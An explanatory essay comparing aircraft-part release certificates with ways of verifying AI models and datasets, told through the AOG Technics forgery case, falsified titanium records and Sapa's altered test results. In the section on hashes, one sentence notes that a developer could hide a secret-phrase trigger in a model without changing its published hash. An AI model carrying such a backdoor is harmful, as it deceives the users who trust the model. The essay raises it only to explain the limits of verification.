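# Forged aircraft parts certificates and how to verify the origin of AI models and datasets

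## What a parts certificate vouches for, and its counterparts for AI models and datasets

The main document that accompanies an aircraft part is the authorised release certificate, a one-page form on which a manufacturer, a repair shop or a regulator's delegate states what the part is, what condition it is in and under whose approval it was released. The American version is Form 8130-3 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the European Union's is Form 1 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Mechanics rely on these forms to fit parts without having seen the factory, so a forged form is worth money. The dealer AOG Technics, for example, sold jet-engine parts with altered certificates.

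AI models and training datasets change hands in a similar way to aircraft parts. A laboratory publishes a model's files, other people publish altered copies, and someone further along has to decide whether to run what they have downloaded. Documents of origin exist for both models and datasets, but most kinds are fairly new, and their issuers are subject to far fewer laws than parts makers are. Aviation's forms are a useful comparison because the aviation industry has had decades to learn how such paperwork goes wrong.

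### Why a sound part can be unusable

A mechanic in the EU who finds a clean, undamaged hydraulic valve in a storeroom may not fit it without papers. EASA's eligibility rule has three conditions: the part must be in a condition for safe operation, carry the prescribed markings, and come with a Form 1 certifying that the maker followed approved design data. Being undamaged satisfies only the first. Under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex I* (2019), an approved maintenance organisation can issue a Form 1 for a stored item. But if nobody can recover the maintenance records or trace the part to its manufacturer, EASA normally advises classing it as "unsalvageable", a category that also includes parts with defects beyond repair.

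No US rule makes documents a condition of installing a part, according to ASA's *Approved Parts and Their Documentation* (2025), a briefing by the general counsel of the Aviation Suppliers Association. People in the trade often suppose the law is stricter. The installer must use materials good enough to leave the aircraft at least equal to its original condition, and must have objective evidence of that. Tests and calculations can supply the evidence, but they can be expensive, so in practice most people want the form.

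Even in the United States, though, showing that a part matches its approved design is not enough to get a Form 8130-3. The FAA's instructions for completing the form, Order 8130.21J of September 2025, also require evidence that the part was produced under an FAA approval.

The certificate matters because an inspector can see only some of what determines a part's quality. Measuring a valve with a calliper confirms its dimensions, but doesn't reveal which alloy went into the casting, how long the metal spent in the furnace, or whether the maker scrapped the rest of the batch. Regulators therefore approve a design and a production system, and rely on the system to turn out good parts. The certificate connects one part to that system, and a part without its certificate loses that connection, whatever its quality.

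Standard parts, such as nuts and bolts that anyone may make to a published specification, are the main exception. EU law does not require a Form 1 for them, but the installer still needs a document in which the maker declares the part's name, its number, its conformity to the design data and the date. In the United States, the usual document is a certificate of conformance. The two systems also define standard parts differently. For example, ASA says that parts built to Airbus's private standards count as standard parts in Europe but need a Form 1 in the American system.

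### The form, block by block

Order 8130.21J sets out what the issuer enters when releasing new parts. The main blocks are these.

| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The approving authority and country |
| 3 | A unique tracking number for the form |
| 4 | Name and address of the issuing organisation |
| 7, 8, 9 | Description, part number, quantity |
| 10 | Serial number, or "N/A" |
| 11 | Status: "NEW", "PROTOTYPE" or "USED" |
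| 12 | Remarks |
| 13a | A box for approved or non-approved design data |
| 13b–13e | Signature, approval number, name, date |
| 14a–14e | The matching entries for a release after maintenance |

Four kinds of signatory may release a new part on this form: an FAA inspector, a private person to whom the FAA has delegated the job (a "designee"), a member of an organisation with similar delegated powers, and a manufacturer whose approved quality system covers the task. Repair stations, airlines and certificated mechanics may sign in block 14 after maintenance. The European form also serves both purposes (EASA, 2015). European manufacturers must issue a release form for their new parts, but American manufacturers need not.

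The signatory need not have made the part. Distributors often ask a designee to issue a form for stock that left the factory without one, and the FAA then requires the issuer to name the actual manufacturer in block 12. The recipient also cannot always look up the signatory. ASA notes that the FAA's public search covers only current individual designees, so it omits those who have retired. There is no public list of the people whom manufacturers and delegated organisations authorise to sign.

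Block 12 contains batch numbers, notes on mandatory safety modifications and, for a prototype part, the statement that it is not eligible for installation on aircraft in service. A clerk who checks only the part number and signature before filing the form can miss that statement.

The form also carries a printed statement of the installer's responsibilities. It helps the installer establish the item's status, but the FAA is clear that it does not approve installation on any particular aircraft. A genuine part with a genuine certificate can therefore still be the wrong part for an aircraft, and the installer has to check. In Europe, this means looking up the aircraft's maintenance data and confirming that the part number, modification status and limitations agree.

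A corrected certificate has an even narrower meaning. An issuer who finds a clerical error may send out a new form, with a new tracking number and date, without inspecting the part again, so the later date shows only when the form was corrected. The prescribed wording on the British equivalent, CAA Form 1, is that the correction "does not cover conformity/condition/release to service".

### Serial numbers, batches and used-up lives

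A part number identifies a design, so ten thousand brackets may share one. Manufacturers add serial numbers, which identify single objects, to parts where differences between specimens matter. For other parts, block 10 reads "N/A" and the most specific identifier is a batch number. EASA advises that fasteners should arrive in a package marked with the specification, part number, batch number and quantity, with matching documents.

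For parts without serial numbers, the link between certificate and parts is weak even when everyone follows the rules. Under the FAA's order, the owner of a bulk shipment may split it by copying the original form, noting on the copy how many items are in that portion, and adding a name, address, date and new tracking number. Legitimate photocopies of genuine certificates are therefore always in circulation, and only the word of whoever filled a bag connects a copy to the ten bolts inside.

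The FAA's *AC 43-9D* (2025), an advisory circular on maintenance records, allows a properly completed Form 8130-3 to serve as the primary identification of an article whose own markings have become illegible. It sensibly advises recording the markings before any work that will remove them. But once the markings are illegible, the article offers no independent way to check the form.

Accurate records matter even more for life-limited parts. The American regulation, eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, defines these as parts with a mandatory replacement limit, and a part's "life status" as the hours, cycles (roughly, flights) or other units it has accumulated against that limit. Two turbine disks may look identical when one is nearly new and the other is a few dozen flights from retirement, so only the record distinguishes them. The Federal Register's *Safe disposition of life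 limited aircraft parts* (2002) gave this as a reason for the rule, since faulty documents may mislead an installer about the life remaining. Anyone who removes such a part must control its life status, for instance by updating a record that gives the part number, serial number and current figure, and anyone who sells the part must pass the record on.

"Back-to-birth" traceability is the trade's term for an unbroken record of a part's history from manufacture to the present owner. In 2009 a lawyer for a helicopter company complained that a local FAA office was demanding it. FAA's *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009) replied that the regulations do not generally require it. Records must show the part's current life status with sufficient certainty, and a full trail to the origin is necessary only when they are too incomplete to establish that status without it. EASA is stricter,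 and its guidance classes life-limited parts with missing or incomplete records as unsalvageable.

Buyers often want the whole history anyway. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, provides a template for it in *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability*, along with forms for recording operating history and for stating that a part was not involved in an accident. A slide in IATA's *LLP Traceability Implementation* (2020) says that the value of used aircraft material is in the paperwork.

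### What changes hands in AI

A downloaded AI model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that software uses to compute the model's outputs. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers save many during training and may release only one, so two files can have the same model name but behave differently.

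A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, perhaps on medical notes or on examples of a preferred writing style. It usually keeps part of the original model's name, but whoever did the extra training may have no connection with the original developer.

A quantized copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, the 14 gigabytes above shrink to about 3.5. The copy closely approximates the original in most uses, but its weights have different values.

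Datasets are collections of text, images or other records used to train or test models. Some are distributed as fixed files. Others are distributed as lists of web addresses, so their contents can change after publication even if the list stays the same.

A fine-tuned model is like an altered aircraft part, and a quantized copy is like a reworked one. A repair station that alters a pump must record the work and sign for it. A hobbyist who quantizes a model and uploads the result has no comparable general duty, but can choose to supply several kinds of documents.

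The simplest counterpart for a model or dataset is a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if any byte changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one sentence or a terabyte.

A digital signature is a value that the issuer computes from a file's bytes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder approved exactly those bytes. It serves the same purpose as the signature in block 13b, except that a pen signature does not depend on the content being signed.

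An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an item, tied to the item by its hash. An issuer might attest that the file with a certain hash came from a certain training program on a certain date. The signature protects the statement from later tampering, but the issuer can still be mistaken or lying.

A bill of materials is a structured list of what a product contains. For software, this is called a software bill of materials (SBOM), and an AI-BOM also lists models and datasets. For a fine-tuned model, the AI-BOM should name the parent model, the added training data and the software libraries.

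A model card is a human-readable document in which the publisher describes a model's origin, training data, intended use and test results. Usually nothing ties the card to a particular file, and the publisher can edit it at any time.

### Four questions

A person deciding whether to accept an item on the strength of a document, be it a bolt or a model, may want answers to any of these:

1. Is this the item described?
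2. Who made it?
3. How did they make it?
4. Is it fit for use?

A release certificate for a new part bears on all four questions, under one authorised signature. The part and serial numbers help to identify the part. The organisation's name, the remarks and the approval number help to identify the maker. The box for approved design data relates to how the maker worked. The same box includes a declaration that the part is in a condition for safe operation, which partly addresses fitness but doesn't establish that the part suits a particular aircraft. With AI models, the answers usually come from separate documents, often from separate people, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another. The same mistake occurs in aviation. FAA's *Eligibility, Quality, and Identification of Aeronautical Replacement Parts* (2010) cautions that when a seller without an FAA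 certificate certifies a shipment as the correct part, the seller is vouching only that the part number matches the purchase order.

A cryptographic hash identifies an AI file much more reliably than a certificate identifies an aircraft part. Suppose a form covers a bag of fifty bolts and has "N/A" in the serial-number block. If a thief replaces them with fifty cheap bolts stamped with the same part number, every entry on the form still matches the contents. A file's hash would reveal such a swap. For example, the SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the five letters "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h changes a single bit, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight among seven billion in a model also produces a different hash. The chance that an unrelated file has a given hash is about one in 10 to the power of 77, and there is no known practical way to construct one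 that does.

But a matching hash doesn't show how the file was made or whether it is fit for use. If a developer trains a model on stolen data, or hides in it a response to a secret phrase, the published hash will still match every download. A bare hash also doesn't identify the maker, since someone who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash published beside it. Identifying the maker requires a signature and a reason to trust the key that produced it.

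A publisher's hash covers only the exact file published, so it doesn't directly help someone who has downloaded a quantized copy, even if the conversion was faithful. That person needs either a new statement from whoever did the conversion, or the original weights and enough information to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

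## The AOG Technics case: how forged certificates passed and how they were caught

Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala set up AOG Technics Ltd in England on 17 February 2015, as its only director and shareholder. The company was a broker that bought aircraft parts and resold them to airlines, repair shops and other brokers. It dealt mainly in parts for the CFM56, the engine on many older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture of France's Safran and the American GE Aerospace, makes the engine. Picken (2026), the judge who sentenced Zamora, noted in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* that AOG did little business before 2019. Between January 2019 and July 2023, it sold more than 60,000 parts with forged release certificates.

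Bloomberg's *Bogus Supplier of Jet-Engine Parts May Have Faked Employees Too* (2023) traced AOG's registered address from a terraced house in Hove, through other homes, to a modern office block in central London. The company had only a "virtual office" there, which the provider offered from £100 a month. The payroll listed four people: Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family's nanny. Yet customers received emails and documents from an accounts manager, two sales staff, a quality manager and a quality director, all of whom Picken thought fictitious. Several had LinkedIn profiles with stock photographs. The face of "Martina Spencer" also appeared on the website of a dementia care specialist. Her profile listed Siemens as a former employer, but Siemens could find no record of her.

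AOG's invented quality staff also let the forgers answer questions about their own certificates, because a customer who doubted a certificate would naturally write to the seller's quality department.

### How Zamora made the certificates

Nobody has established where the parts came from. Picken reasoned that they must have reached AOG either with no certificates or with certificates that Zamora felt unable to use. Such parts are harder to sell and fetch lower prices, so a false certificate raised the value of whatever he had bought.

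Zamora began by altering real certificates. From January 2019 to March 2020, Goncalo Nuno Trinchante, a procurement technician at the maintenance arm of TAP Air Portugal, sent him about 140 apparently genuine ones. Trinchante emailed them as PDF attachments, along with shipping papers, from his personal account to Zamora's, under the subject "certs". Zamora changed some of the details and sent the altered certificates to customers with parts of unknown origin.

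In April 2020 Zamora started making his own certificates. A Spanish graphic designer emailed him editable PDFs of a Safran certificate and of Safran and CFM shipment memos, plus two font files that he had to install to open them. Unlike an old certificate, an editable form lets a forger fill in the details of whatever part he has to sell. From December 2020 to March 2022 Zamora also used Skype to discuss forging documents with another helper, Joao Almeida.

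Press accounts agree with the judge about the people involved, but not about all the dates. Duffy and Philip (2026), in *The Fake Parts, People and PDFs That Duped The Aviation Industry*, a feature for Bloomberg, also describe a Spanish graphic designer and a TAP employee. Berberi (2026), in *The Great Airplane Engine Scam*, an article for the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, writes that the 140 certificates arrived in mid-2018, a few days before Zamora searched the web for a way to hide edits to a PDF. Picken mentions the same search, which investigators found on Zamora's iPhone, but does not date it, and he describes the certificates as arriving by email over fifteen months. The judge's dates are safer, but the charge covered only the period from January 2019, so Zamora may have begun earlier. Berberi also describes the TAP employee as a maintenance worker, whereas Picken places him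 in logistics, which probably explains his access to so many certificates.

Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices. The certificates imitated forms from the EU, the United States, the UK, Singapore and China. Zamora sometimes used one certificate for several sales of the same type of part. To support the certificates, he forged "trace documents", which record a part's age, source and previous owners. These included 93 shipment memos recording purchases by AOG directly from Safran, and at least 41 material certification forms.

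A careful buyer who asked for more evidence therefore received more forgeries, which were consistent with one another. Consistency between documents is evidence that they are genuine only if they come from different people. The same applies to an AI model whose model card, bill of materials and training log all come from a single uploader.

A digital signature on the original PDFs would have exposed the edits to the TAP certificates, but it would not have stopped Zamora from sending a genuine certificate with washers it was not issued for.

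### What the sums of money measure

The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecuted Zamora, described the scheme as a £39.3 million fraud in *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. According to Picken, AOG's total revenue from January 2019 to July 2023 was far less, about £7.7 million, on 276 invoices to 67 customers for 65,014 parts. About £6.9 million of this came from sales with false certificates, on 211 invoices to 50 customers for 60,234 parts. Those parts averaged about £115 each.

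The £39.3 million is the SFO's estimate of what other companies lost, compiled from figures supplied by some of the affected firms. It is about nine times the £4.38 million for which AOG had sold the 47,407 parts involved. The estimate leaves out firms that supplied no figures and future business lost by companies that had handled the parts. But Zamora's barrister pointed out that some items might overlap, such as American Airlines' costs for leasing replacement engines and its lost profits from grounded aircraft.

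American Airlines put its costs at $29.2 million for 28 engines, including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines and $11.8 million for repair labour and materials. TAP lost about €6.6 million, nearly half of it from profitable work it turned away while it dealt with the problem. It had bought 34,372 of the falsely certified parts, more than half of the total, at an average of about £35 each. Removing even a cheap part such as a washer can require taking an engine off the wing and opening it up.

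### The damper

TAP began buying from AOG in April 2022, two years after its own employee last emailed certificates to Zamora. By the summer of 2023, AOG's parts were in 52 engines, some of which belonged to other airlines that used TAP's engine shop. The fraud came to light through a damper, a small part that reduces vibration in the engine's low-pressure turbine.

Accounts differ on how TAP came to suspect the damper. Berberi writes that technicians fitting it saw clear signs of wear, although AOG had sold it as new. In a High Court filing quoted by Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson for Reuters, CFM likewise said that the part "appeared to be older than represented". The judge, Picken, does not mention wear. In his account, TAP and CFM had been discussing the correct configuration of these dampers since 27 February 2023, and around 21 June TAP mentioned that it had also received some from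 AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate. The accounts are compatible, since a technical query about a part is a good reason to look at it closely. But if the judge's account is complete, chance played a large role, because TAP happened to be talking to the manufacturer about the same type of part that AOG had supplied.

TAP then sent the certificate's details to Safran. Within hours, by Berberi's account, Safran replied that the person whose signature was on the form did not work there. It advised TAP not to use any part with a certificate signed in that name. The purchase-order numbers were also false, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Ordered To Provide Details Of Engine Parts Transactions*. TAP reviewed its other purchases from AOG and handed over 24 more certificates, which CFM also found to be forgeries.

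Meanwhile, TAP had contacted the seller. On 27 June Zamora apologised for the "confusion". The next day "David Stevens", the quality director, wrote that it was "imperative" for TAP to return the parts so that his team could inspect them and trace the paperwork problem. TAP refused and kept the parts in quarantine, as the procedure for suspected unapproved parts requires. Returning them would have meant losing the physical evidence. On 5 July Safran confirmed that both the certificate and the shipment memo were forgeries, and on 13 July TAP informed the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

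An inspector might have caught the forgeries in a separate batch of parts from the paper alone. AOG had sold TAP bushings (sleeves that line a hole) for another GE engine, the CF6, with forged FAA forms. FAA's *Unapproved Parts Notification* (2023) lists the features that might give the forms away. The part number was real, but the description beside it was too short. The printed statement of the installer's responsibilities, which GE never removes, was missing. The typeface and shading also differed from GE's usual layout. TAP bought nothing from AOG before April 2022, so these forms probably date from the period when Zamora was making his own. That might explain the errors, which an edited original would be less likely to contain.

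The table sets the faults in both sets of documents beside what an inspector would have needed in order to see them.

| Entry | Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Status, "new" (damper) | The part looked used | The part itself |
| Signature (damper) | No such employee at Safran | Safran's staff records |
| Purchase-order number (CFM56 parts) | No such order | The manufacturer's order records |
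| Description (bushing) | "Bushing" instead of "BUSHING SHRD (IGV)" | A genuine GE form for the same part |
| Installer's responsibilities (bushing) | Printed text missing | A blank copy of the official form |
| Layout (bushing) | Bold type where GE uses plain; blocks 14a–14e not greyed out | A genuine GE form for a new part |

A buyer could have found the missing text alone, because the FAA's form is public. To spot the wrong description and layout, the buyer would have needed a genuine GE form for comparison, which a large engine shop probably has on file. Only the manufacturer could confirm whether the signature and order number were real. Forgers could also read the FAA's notice and correct errors such as the typeface, but they couldn't put an invented signatory on Safran's payroll.

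### Why earlier buyers had not noticed

Most of the parts were hard for an inspector to verify. CFM said that some were turbine blades but most were routine items such as nuts and bolts, according to Insurance Journal's *Jet Engine Maker CFM Says Suspect Parts Reached its Own Repair Shops* (2023). Such small parts often have no serial number to compare with the maker's records. A used damper may show signs of use, but a washer from an unknown source can look exactly like one from Safran. A photocopied certificate would not have seemed odd either, because so many legitimate copies were in circulation.

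The forgeries were also convincing. Picken called them "almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates", and their worst errors were in details that buyers could not look up. In 2019, for example, a Florida firm bought a turbine blade from AOG with a certificate signed by one "Geoffrey Chirac". A French surname on a French manufacturer's form is hardly suspicious in itself, and the buyer had no list of Safran's signatories, though Hepher and colleagues suggest that the surname of a former French president might have been a warning sign.

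Safran had such a list, and issuers of certificates must keep copies so that others can verify them later. A routine call to the issuer would therefore have exposed the forgeries at any time after January 2019, but regulators did not ask the whole industry to make that call for AOG's parts until August 2023. If buyers had been calling regularly, the scheme could hardly have lasted four and a half years. Zamora's reuse of certificates also went unnoticed because each customer saw only its own copy. A duplicate would have stood out only to someone who collected copies from several customers, such as the supposed issuer.

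Many of the companies that ended up with the parts had never dealt with AOG. American Airlines bought from suppliers that had bought from AOG, and it relied on the records those suppliers passed on. Developers and makers of aircraft parts need a regulator's approval, but distributors such as AOG do not. Transonic Aviation, a voluntary accreditor, had listed AOG as a client.

Even so, some observers blame the buyers. Addison Schonland, an analyst at the consultancy AirInsight, told Berberi that the buyers had put savings ahead of verification and should have checked AOG against FAA and EASA lists and flagged it as new and unknown. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) found it disturbing that sophisticated customers, who should have been able to vet the supplier, "were nonetheless duped". A forensics specialist told Bloomberg that due diligence should easily uncover fake LinkedIn profiles.

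The criticism is fair with regard to the company's front, since an afternoon of phone calls to the former employers of AOG's managers would have raised serious doubts. The regulators' lists would have helped less, because a legitimate distributor that needs no approval may not appear on them. Vetting AOG would not have helped an airline whose own supplier was a real company with a good record.

Like its customers, the manufacturer, CFM, took in AOG's parts, even though it could have checked the certificates against its own records or those of its parent companies. FlightGlobal reported that CFM reviewed all 587 of its external material suppliers and found four instances in which AOG's parts had entered its own facilities. Sixteen of the affected engines were in CFM-associated shops. Picken did not fault the buyers, because he held that they were entitled to assume that the certificates were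 genuine and that an approved inspector had already verified the parts.

### Finding the parts

On 4 August 2023 the European and British regulators told owners, airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for anything bought from AOG, "directly or indirectly", and to ask the organisation named on each part's certificate whether it had issued the certificate. If it had not, they were to quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already in an engine. Singapore's regulator, CAAS, gave similar advice three weeks later in *Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2023).

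A direct customer could follow this advice by checking for AOG's invoices, but an airline that bought a part two sales later might not have had AOG's name in its purchasing system. AOG could have supplied the missing information, but EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* stated that the company had not disclosed where it got the parts or the certificates. Between 18 August and 11 September, AOG's lawyers gave the CAA supplier and customer details, but only for parts the regulator had already questioned. By 18 September the CAA had learned of more parts and had to send a second list.

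On 7 September CFM, GE and Safran sued AOG and Zamora in London to obtain the records of every sale. They wanted the customers' names to locate the parts, and the suppliers' names to judge how dangerous the parts were. An unused surplus part that has lost its papers is less worrying than a worn one cleaned up and sold as new. Their lawyers also feared that AOG would destroy evidence, according to Claims Journal's *GE Tells Judge UK Firm Sold Thousands of Bogus Jet-Engine Parts* (2023).

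AOG did not answer the allegation of forgery at the hearing on 20 September, which concerned procedure. Its lawyers said it was cooperating fully with the CAA, but they objected to the scale of the manufacturers' request and called the details sought "onerous". They said there was no evidence that every part had to come out of the supply chain, and that, with the CAA already investigating, the demand went "far beyond what is necessary" for public safety. Its barrister, Tom Cleaver, argued that GE did not need a mass of documents merely to contact possible buyers. He said everybody knew by then that parts from AOG were not necessarily the manufacturers' own (Tobin and Hepher, 2023, *UK firm sold thousands of unverified jet engine parts*).

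Cleaver's last point helps only those who know that they have parts from AOG. The objection to the volume of documents is stronger, since a list of customers would have been enough to begin warning people, but it would not have shown which certificates were false or where the parts had come from. Mr Justice Meade gave AOG 14 days to disclose invoices, release certificates, shipment memos and purchase orders for 230 transactions. Quadrant Chambers' *High Court orders disclosure of sales of GE and CFM jet engine*, an account from the manufacturers' barristers, describes the order as covering all sales of GE and CFM engine parts since 2015. The order also required AOG to disclose the names and addresses of the true sellers.

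The number of engines known to be affected rose throughout this period. CFM had identified 68 when it sued, according to Aviation Week's *CFM Suit Seeks Information Linked To Parts Broker’s Falsified Records*, and 96 by the time of the hearing. The count was 126 on 4 October, the day AOG handed over its records, so the court order did not contribute to that figure. According to Aviation Week's *CFM Reviewing Records From AOG Technics On Parts Sales*, CFM and GE by then had 95 forged documents: 92 European certificates, one Chinese and two American.

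After reviewing the records, CFM counted 145 affected engines and 180 forged documents. Air Freight News' *GE, Safran find bogus parts on more jet engines in AOG probe* puts the fleet at 22,600 engines at that time, so about 0.6 per cent were affected. The records from AOG nearly doubled the number of known forgeries but added only 19 engines. The industry's own searches had apparently found most of the engines already, though nobody could have been sure of that without the sales records.

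In February 2026, Berberi used data from the aviation analytics firm Cirium to report a higher figure of about 200 affected engines out of some 21,000 in service, which is still under 1 per cent. He does not say how this figure relates to CFM's 145. Airlines may have found more parts after October 2023, or Cirium may have counted differently.

### Whether any part failed in service

No source reports an accident, engine failure or other in-service incident caused by a part from AOG. In September 2023, EASA had no reports of problems, and CFM said the same of its engines. Broderick's Aviation Week report, *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026), found that this was still true after the sentencing. None of the parts identified during CFM's 2023 inquiries was life-limited, so the fraud seems not to have involved the engines' most critical disks and shafts.

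This is partly reassuring. Some of the parts had been in circulation since 2019, and in October 2023 CFM had no reports of outright counterfeits. It feared that sellers could use false papers to pass off old parts as new, or to sell parts without the traceability that safety depends on. But worn parts can work for a long time before they fail, and airlines began removing AOG's parts as soon as they found them. Even before that, fewer than 1 per cent of CFM56 engines had any, so a modest increase in the risk of failure might well have produced no incident.

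In his basis of plea, a written account submitted with his guilty plea, Zamora said he had believed all the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any of them. He also said he had expected customers to do their own checks. Picken replied that nobody could know whether the parts were new or would have qualified for certificates, or whether inspections would have found a defect.

### The prosecution

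The SFO opened its investigation on 31 October 2023. On 6 December officers searched Zamora's home in Surrey and arrested him. He answered "no comment" to their questions but gave them a prepared statement accepting responsibility for the false certificates and admitting that AOG had sometimes sold parts as the original manufacturers' when they were not. His phone's web history included a search for "aviation company faking aviation parts certs", as well as the one about hiding edits to a PDF.

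The SFO charged Zamora with fraudulent trading on 28 May 2025, and he pleaded guilty on 1 December. The offence has a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Bloomberg's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). On 23 February 2026, Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months, after reducing a seven-year term by a third for the guilty plea. Zamora will serve up to half of the sentence in custody. Picken also banned him from acting as a company director for eight years.

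Picken accepted that AOG's business had originally been legitimate. Zamora said the forgeries began as a shortcut to help a new company get established, and that he then could not stop. The SFO is still pursuing the proceeds of the crime. A separate investigation in Portugal into other people's involvement was continuing at the time of the sentence, with three people in custody, according to Newswav's *Former DJ sold nearly £7m of counterfeit aircraft parts*.

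## False documents from genuine suppliers: titanium, aluminium and repair tags

Safran exposed the AOG Technics damper certificate as a forgery within hours of being asked, because the signatory did not work there. Calling the issuer is less useful when the firm named on a document did issue it but the contents are false. It can also fail when an honest firm has repeated a supplier's false statement. Both have happened in aviation and spaceflight, with false documents coming from real manufacturers, test laboratories and inspectors.

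### Titanium sold under another producer's name

Around 2019, Turkish Aerospace Industries bought a batch of titanium from a supplier in China and resold it to several companies that make aircraft parts. Those companies supplied parts to Spirit AeroSystems, which builds fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus. Spirit used the parts in aircraft built between 2019 and 2023, including some Boeing 737 Max and 787 jets and Airbus A220s. Walker (2024) reported this in the New York Times article *FAA investigating counterfeit titanium in Boeing and Airbus jets*, citing people familiar with the matter.

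The titanium came with certificates of conformity, which record a metal's quality, how the producer made it and where it came from. An employee of the Chinese seller appears to have named the source on them as Baoji Titanium Industry, a firm that often supplies verified titanium. Baoji said it did not know the seller and had no dealings with it. The true origin was still unclear when Walker wrote. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Aircraft Parts Fraud* (2024), certificates of conformity are easier to manipulate than release certificates.

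Titanium International Group, an Italian company that had bought some of the metal from the Turkish firm, raised the first doubts. In December 2023 it noticed that the titanium looked different from its usual deliveries and that the certificates seemed inauthentic. It told Spirit that it had not known this when it bought the metal in 2019. A parts supplier also found small corrosion holes in the material. In January 2024 Spirit told Boeing and Airbus that it could not verify the source. Boeing reported the matter to the FAA, and Italy's aviation authority reported it to EASA, which began its own investigation, according to *FAA, EASA probe Boeing, Airbus Ti parts* (2024) by the commodity news service Argus.

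Spirit quarantined the suspect parts and began testing. Its spokesman cited more than 1,000 tests by June 2024, according to the Associated Press' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing*. The metal was the right grade for aircraft, but Spirit could not confirm that it had gone through the approved manufacturing process. Walker reports that it passed some of the materials tests and failed others.

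A laboratory can identify an alloy from a small sample, but it cannot easily reconstruct the forging and heating that also affect the metal's strength. This is why Gregg Brown, Spirit's head of quality, said nobody could verify the parts' airworthiness without knowing where the metal came from and how it had been handled.

Boeing and Airbus were more reassuring. Boeing said tests indicated the correct alloy and aircraft in service could keep flying safely, though it was removing affected parts from undelivered aircraft. Airbus said numerous tests on parts from the same source showed that the A220 was airworthy. In the remarks quoted, neither company addressed the tests that the metal failed. Their statements are still compatible with Brown's, because an engineer can judge an aircraft safe for now without being able to certify where its metal came from.

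The Associated Press asked why anyone had falsified the documents if the alloy was correct. One possible answer is that metal from an unknown source is hard to sell to aircraft makers, however good it is, and Baoji's name made it saleable.

### The A220 pylon directives

Almost two years later, falsified titanium documents led to mandatory work on the A220, whose engines are attached to the wings by structures called pylons that include metal links. On 10 March 2026 the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, issued *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-13* (2026), which warned that some of these links might be made of the wrong titanium alloy because somebody had falsified the material's certification documents. The wrong alloy could make the links weaker than intended, leading to early damage or failure.

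In June Transport Canada replaced this with *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-27* (2026), which took effect on the 22nd. Operators must replace an affected link before it reaches 8,500 flight cycles or 17,000 flight hours, whichever comes first. At six flights a day, a link would reach 8,500 cycles in just under four years. Upper links with repairs outside the approved limits need individual instructions from the manufacturer instead. Nobody may fit an affected link to any A220.

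The June directive mainly corrected mistakes in the March one. The March directive had inadvertently given operators 90 days to look for affected side links, and it had not made clear whether the cycles and hours were the aircraft's or the link's. The regulator confirmed that they are the link's. An operator therefore needs the link's own usage history, which may differ from the aircraft's if somebody has replaced or moved the link.

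The search for affected links depends on serial numbers. The upper links on 11 aircraft need checking against a list in the manufacturer's service bulletin. Only three side links have suspect serial numbers, but the replacement rule covers 53 aircraft, presumably because the regulator could not tell which aircraft had those links. In both groups, a link counts as affected if nobody can determine its serial number.

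No public document confirms that the metal covered by the directives came from the same batch as the metal discovered in 2024. Transport Canada does not identify the seller, the producer named on the false documents, or the date of purchase. Still, the two cases strongly resemble each other, since both involve titanium with falsified documents on the same aircraft model. The A220 part that Walker described, a heat shield for the component joining the engine to the airframe, was also close to the pylon links.

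But heat shields and links are different parts, and the 2024 tests indicated the correct alloy, whereas the directives concern one that may be incorrect. The alloy difference doesn't settle whether the cases are connected, because the regulator wrote only that the alloy could be wrong and reported no test showing that it was. The links might come from the same batch, a later delivery by the same seller, or a separate fraud.

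### Sapa's altered test results

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon manufacturer now called Hydro Extrusion Portland, made aluminium extrusions, which are lengths of metal pushed through a shaped opening. For at least 19 years, some of its employees changed failing test results to passing ones. The company and its parent both admitted this in 2019. The parent's admission is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), which describes the methods in unusual detail.

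The tests were tensile tests, in which a machine slowly stretches a metal sample until it breaks. They measure the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, the maximum stress it can bear, and how far it stretches before breaking. Published specifications set a minimum for each. If a batch failed and could not pass a retest, Sapa was supposed to scrap it.

At one plant, the laboratory returned results on a paper form. The plant manager and others changed a 1 or a 2 into a 7, or covered a failing number with correction fluid and wrote in a better one. They then wrote "OK" beside it, and an assistant typed the false number onto the customer's certificate. The manager, who was colour-blind, sometimes used a different colour of ink from the laboratory's.

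In one 2002 order, for example, two contractors wanted about 45 extrusions for US government work. After metal for the order failed testing twice, Sapa told one of the contractors and promised a new batch. An outside laboratory tested four samples of the new batch, and all four failed. On one of the laboratory's forms, Sapa's staff changed a failing stretch result of 5 to a passing 8, covered a second failing result, and added one contractor's name beside the other's. They then issued certificates to both contractors. Some of the metal went to the Missile Defense Agency, part of the US Department of Defense.

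Dennis Balius, who supervised the main plant's testing laboratory, led a second, computer-based scheme. He wrote instructions for correcting typing errors in test records, and laboratory staff used them to alter failing results. In emails he told them to "bump" or "move" a result. He also had them run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before audits and customer visits.

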